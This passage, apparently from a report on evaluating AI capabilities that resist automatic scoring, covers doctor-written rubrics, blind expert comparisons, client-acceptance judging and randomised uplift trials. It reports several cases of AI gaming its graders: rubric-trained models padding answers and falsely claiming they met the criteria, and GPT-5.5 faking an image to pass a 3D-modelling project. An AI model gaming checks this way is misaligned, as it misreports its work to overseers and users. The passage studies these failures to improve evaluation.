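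The harm depended more on whether measured and unmeasured work shared the same limited effort. An eye clinic has a fixed number of appointments, so giving one to a new patient leaves one fewer for follow-ups. This is the extreme case of competition in the economists' multitask model. Schools were under less strain because they had extra money and because a child who reads better can also learn more from a science book. In a doctor's surgery, a nurse who has the scales out for one patient can easily weigh the next. AI developers face both situations, since their engineers' time is limited but a model's training on one task can carry over to others.

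Outside checks also helped, mainly by showing which gains were real. The national exam did this for American schools and the patient survey for English emergency departments. Both worked because the people under pressure had nothing to gain by manipulating them. But a check protects patients only if somebody acts on it in time. The eye hospital's incident forms recorded the harm, which the star ratings did not count. A limit on follow-up delays would have stopped the hospital from meeting its target by postponing follow-ups.

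Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits of the data, some uncertainty about what inspectors will measure and when, and in-person visits. They think a visitor to a failing heart surgery unit in Bristol might have learned from its distressed staff what the statistics alone didn't show. These remedies cost more than collecting hospitals' own figures, and inspectors can also be misled. But the remedies make it harder to raise a score without doing the work, and they give staff a chance to mention problems that nobody thought to measure.

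## Ways of testing capabilities that have no simple score

Like hospital inspectors, AI evaluators can look beyond the figures that are easy to collect, but this costs more. When no program can grade a piece of work, they can list what a good answer should contain, ask professionals to compare answers, judge whole projects as a client would, or measure how well people perform with the system's help.

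### Doctors' criteria turned into points

OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric written by doctors. Each criterion in a rubric describes one thing a reply should or shouldn't do and carries a positive or negative number of points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The grader decides only whether the reply meets each criterion.

Suppose a user writes that their father has sudden chest pain and is sweating. A rubric might contain these criteria:

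- +10: tells the user to call an ambulance now
- +4: asks about the father's medicines and allergies
- +3: explains why the symptoms are worrying
- +3: names possible causes
- −8: suggests waiting until morning

The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, which is 20 here. A reply that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 50%. So does a reply that meets the other three positive criteria but never mentions an ambulance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of adding up criteria, since an answer that misses the critical one can make up the points on easier ones. A rubric writer can reduce the problem by grouping criteria and awarding points only when a reply meets every criterion in the group.

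Doctors spend time writing the rubrics, but a language model, GPT-4.1, can then apply them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used it to grade 3,474 of Google's AI summaries for medical searches against a total of 41,180 criteria. At a minute per criterion, a doctor would have needed almost 700 hours.

HealthBench includes 60,896 verdicts by doctors on 29,511 replies, about two per reply, for checking such graders. The check uses macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to the criteria doctors marked as met and those they marked as not met. If doctors marked 90% as met, a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 90% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

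*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading models scored between 0.79 and 0.81 for agreement with human experts, about the same as the experts' agreement with one another. The model judge in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, averaged 0.83 for agreement with two groups of doctors. The difficult cases were often replies that sounded reasonable but omitted something, such as which symptoms would require emergency care.

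Agreement is much lower on broad qualities. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests how well models explain things to patients who are leaving hospital. Three model judges rated the quality of the conversations, and their ratings correlated only weakly with doctors' ratings, at about 0.28. Doctors agreed with one another about as poorly. A better model judge might not have helped, because the doctors had no firm shared standard for it to match.

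### Training on rubrics

Developers can also use a rubric as the reward in training. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this with a small model that answered medical and scientific questions, using a second model to award the points. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check whether the small model's answers really met the criteria for which it had just begun to earn credit.

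When a weaker grader was used in training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the new credits it gave to medical answers early on and 65% at the end. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for something the answer only implied.

Better grading solved only part of the problem. The three stronger models compared answers from before and after training with the better grader. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Training made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

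The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to whether an answer contained something, and only 9% to whether it was correct or avoided a fault. In HealthBench, the split was 76% to 23%. Listing the facts a reply should mention is much easier for a doctor than listing all the ways it could mislead. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the team didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. Also, all the judges in the comparison were language models.

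Other experiments found similar problems. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly declared that its answer met the rubric even when the required derivation was missing. After 600 training steps, all eight of its answers received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts, so it could learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that gains on unfamiliar kinds of question grew and then shrank during training. It proposes grading with a random selection of the criteria so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list.

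### Professionals comparing work blind

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, graders judge each piece of work as a whole. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. A typical task takes a professional seven hours and ends in a document, spreadsheet, design or similar product. Another expert in the same occupation ranks the human and AI versions without knowing which is which. In the first results, experts judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, to be at least as good as the professional's.

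Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They could penalise any fault they noticed, including ones a rubric writer would not have thought of, but they could also weigh the same faults differently. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Presentation also affected the experts' judgments. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work, including how the pages looked, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

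OpenAI trained a model to imitate the experts, and it agreed with them 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders, but cheaper substitutes are already in use. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much energy AI uses for such work, relied on a single model judge. The study compared three candidate judges, which agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of cases. Similar models can share the same mistakes, so this doesn't show that the judges would agree with an expert, even though the rate is slightly higher than the experts' 71% agreement with one another.

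### Projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement or a 3D model of a ring. Freelancers had already completed most of these projects for clients. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average. The AI agents received the same instructions and files, and three trained evaluators decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

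The team first tried a rubric for each project. The rubrics were often insufficient, especially in design, because work could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost all the early AI work failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. More convincingly, the team reviewed every project marked as a success and found no wrongly failed work in a random sample of 50. Agreement needs measuring again now that many more projects pass, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the AI's work improved.

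The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November of that year Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The increase over those 13 months is equivalent to going from 6 completed projects to 99, out of 240.

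Changes to the test set-up account for some of the rise. The first agents could spend at most $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety later allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. It also gave the agents more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent to criticise the work. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 in the same set-up, except that Fable 5 had a larger budget because its prices were higher.

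Such a fast rise refutes the claim that AI improves only at tasks a program can score, but automatic scoring may still drive much of the progress. Many of the projects involve writing code or producing files that an agent can open and check, so skills learned from training on automatically scored tasks may have carried over. Developers may also have trained their models on similar projects, using rubrics or human graders. Evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict, so the index shows rapid progress on work that people can judge quickly. That progress may not extend to work that takes months to judge.

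A high score also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, Epoch AI, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the organisation's standard for an employee.

The Center for AI Safety tried to save money by using an automated judge, which it adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models, the judge passed more than twice as many projects as human evaluators did: 17.9% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models almost correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge could catch this only by inspecting the 3D file in the relevant software, which current models are still poor at operating.

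### Randomised trials with people

An uplift trial compares how people perform with and without an AI system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff assessed the results with laboratory instruments and didn't know which group a sample came from, so disagreement between judges was a minor concern.

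Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models had done well on biology benchmarks, some better than experts, but they did little to help novices with laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they counted steps instead of finished tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Using pooled data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

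Trials of AI tutors show how much the result can depend on the setting. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress, and that stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that the learning site Khan Academy produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, that the gains were similar with and without an AI tutor, and that students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied classes taught by 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course.

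The trials differed in the tutor, the students' age, the teacher's role and the outcome, so they can't show which difference mattered. Teachers leading the sessions may have helped in Sierra Leone, and students can't learn much from a tutor they don't use. A benchmark that graded only a tutor's explanations would miss both effects.

### Hours of work and the pace of releases

The table gives estimates of the human time needed to test one AI system once the tasks exist. The estimate for the biology trial includes all participants' time.

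| Test | Who or what judges | Human time | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | A language model | Almost none | About 0.8 (macro-F1, leading models against experts) |
| Remote Labor Index | Three trained evaluators per project | About 140 hours | 94.4%, when nearly all work failed |
| GDPval, 220 public tasks | Nine expert comparisons per task | About 2,000 hours | 71% |
| Biology trial | Laboratory instruments | About 22,600 hours | Not reported |

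Even 140 hours is a burden when developers release a new model every few weeks. Scale Labs acknowledges on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page that manual evaluation makes it hard to test new agents often. Two new models came out during the biology trial, and the organisers gave participants access to both. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, so its estimate of how much AI helps novices applies to models that developers had already begun to replace.

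Some findings from trials still hold after the tested models are replaced. For example, students may ignore the next AI tutor too, and novices may still be unable to tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one. Evaluators could use an occasional trial to check a cheaper test, as doctors used trials to check blood pressure as a proxy for patients' health. If people did better with one model than another in both the trial and a simulated version of the task, the simulation would be a more credible substitute until the next trial.

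### What still goes untested

These methods can assess much of what a program can't score, but benchmarks that use them still leave out work that is hard to judge. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires a team, contact with a client or a long wait for results, which rules out tutoring and project management. Both benchmarks therefore cover little of a manager's job. The Remote Labor Index started with 64 categories of freelance work and ended with 23. Not every category was dropped because it was hard to judge. Content writing, for example, was excluded partly because AI could already do much of it.

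Rubrics can also narrow what a test measures. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that narrow, case-specific criteria, such as whether the system asked about warning signs, gave more repeatable results than several broader ratings of the consultation. A test builder who wants repeatable scores therefore has a reason to keep the narrow criteria and drop the broader ratings, even though the broader ratings are better suited to qualities such as empathy. Trials can measure almost any effect on people, but organisers tend to choose outcomes they can count within weeks, such as test scores.

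However, what a rubric can list can change over time. A researcher asked 12 language models from different years to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper, in which two programs debate what digit an image shows, and listed 14 requirements for a correct version. Almost no attempt produced a fully working experiment until GPT-5, so by that measure the skill seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, more than two years earlier.

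In 2023 the task would have looked impossible to reward, because every attempt would have failed, leaving no difference in score to learn from. Once models could write parts of the program, the 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. A task may therefore look unmeasurable partly because nobody has yet produced an attempt good enough to grade.

This gives some hope for harder cases, but the experiment already had a correct version, which many of those cases lack. Partial credit can also mislead. Some models wrote nearly correct programs but left out a minus sign, which made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete. A checklist that weighted each requirement equally could give such a program 13 points out of 14, even though the program would no longer be testing a debate.

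### Reporting what nobody has tested

Evaluators can't test everything, but they can list the untested capabilities beside the scores. Suppose the funeral company that applied for a certificate has to report on its chatbot. Before looking at any tests, its staff read a sample of conversations and list what customers need. They then record the evidence for each need and mark whether it is direct or only a proxy.

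| What customers need | Share of conversations | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal steps after a death | 45% | Direct: a lawyer checked 400 answers | 96% correct |
| Prices and arrangements | 30% | Direct: staff checked 300 quotes | 99% correct |
| Comfort | 15% | Proxy: a language model applied a rubric | 88% of points |
| Help with a family disagreement | 9% | None: counsellors disagree about what good help is | Untested |
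| Recognising someone in danger | 1% | Direct: actors held 50 conversations | Missed 3 |

The direct results cover only 76% of conversations and average 97% when weighted by use. The company could truthfully advertise the 97%, but it should also publish the range for all conversations. If all the untested conversations went badly, 74% would go well overall, and if they all went well, 98% would.

The average excludes the rubric score for comfort because nobody has checked whether high-scoring replies comfort people. The last row needs to be considered separately, since a failure there could lead to someone's death but barely affects an average weighted by use. Three misses in 50 conversations are also consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

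If a capability is untested, its entry should name a feasible next test. It shouldn't be counted as a failure, as psychotherapies missing from the official list sometimes were. For family disagreements, counsellors could compare the chatbot's replies with those of experienced staff without knowing which were which, even if the counsellors agreed only some of the time. Every result also needs a date and a model version, because the company may switch models next month.

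A company that writes its own list of capabilities can leave off any that would embarrass it, so an outside evaluator should compare the list with customers' complaints. When a listed capability has no result, the company may also be tempted to fill the gap with a score from the easiest available rubric. If the report labels that score as a proxy, customers can at least see that nobody has tested the capability directly.
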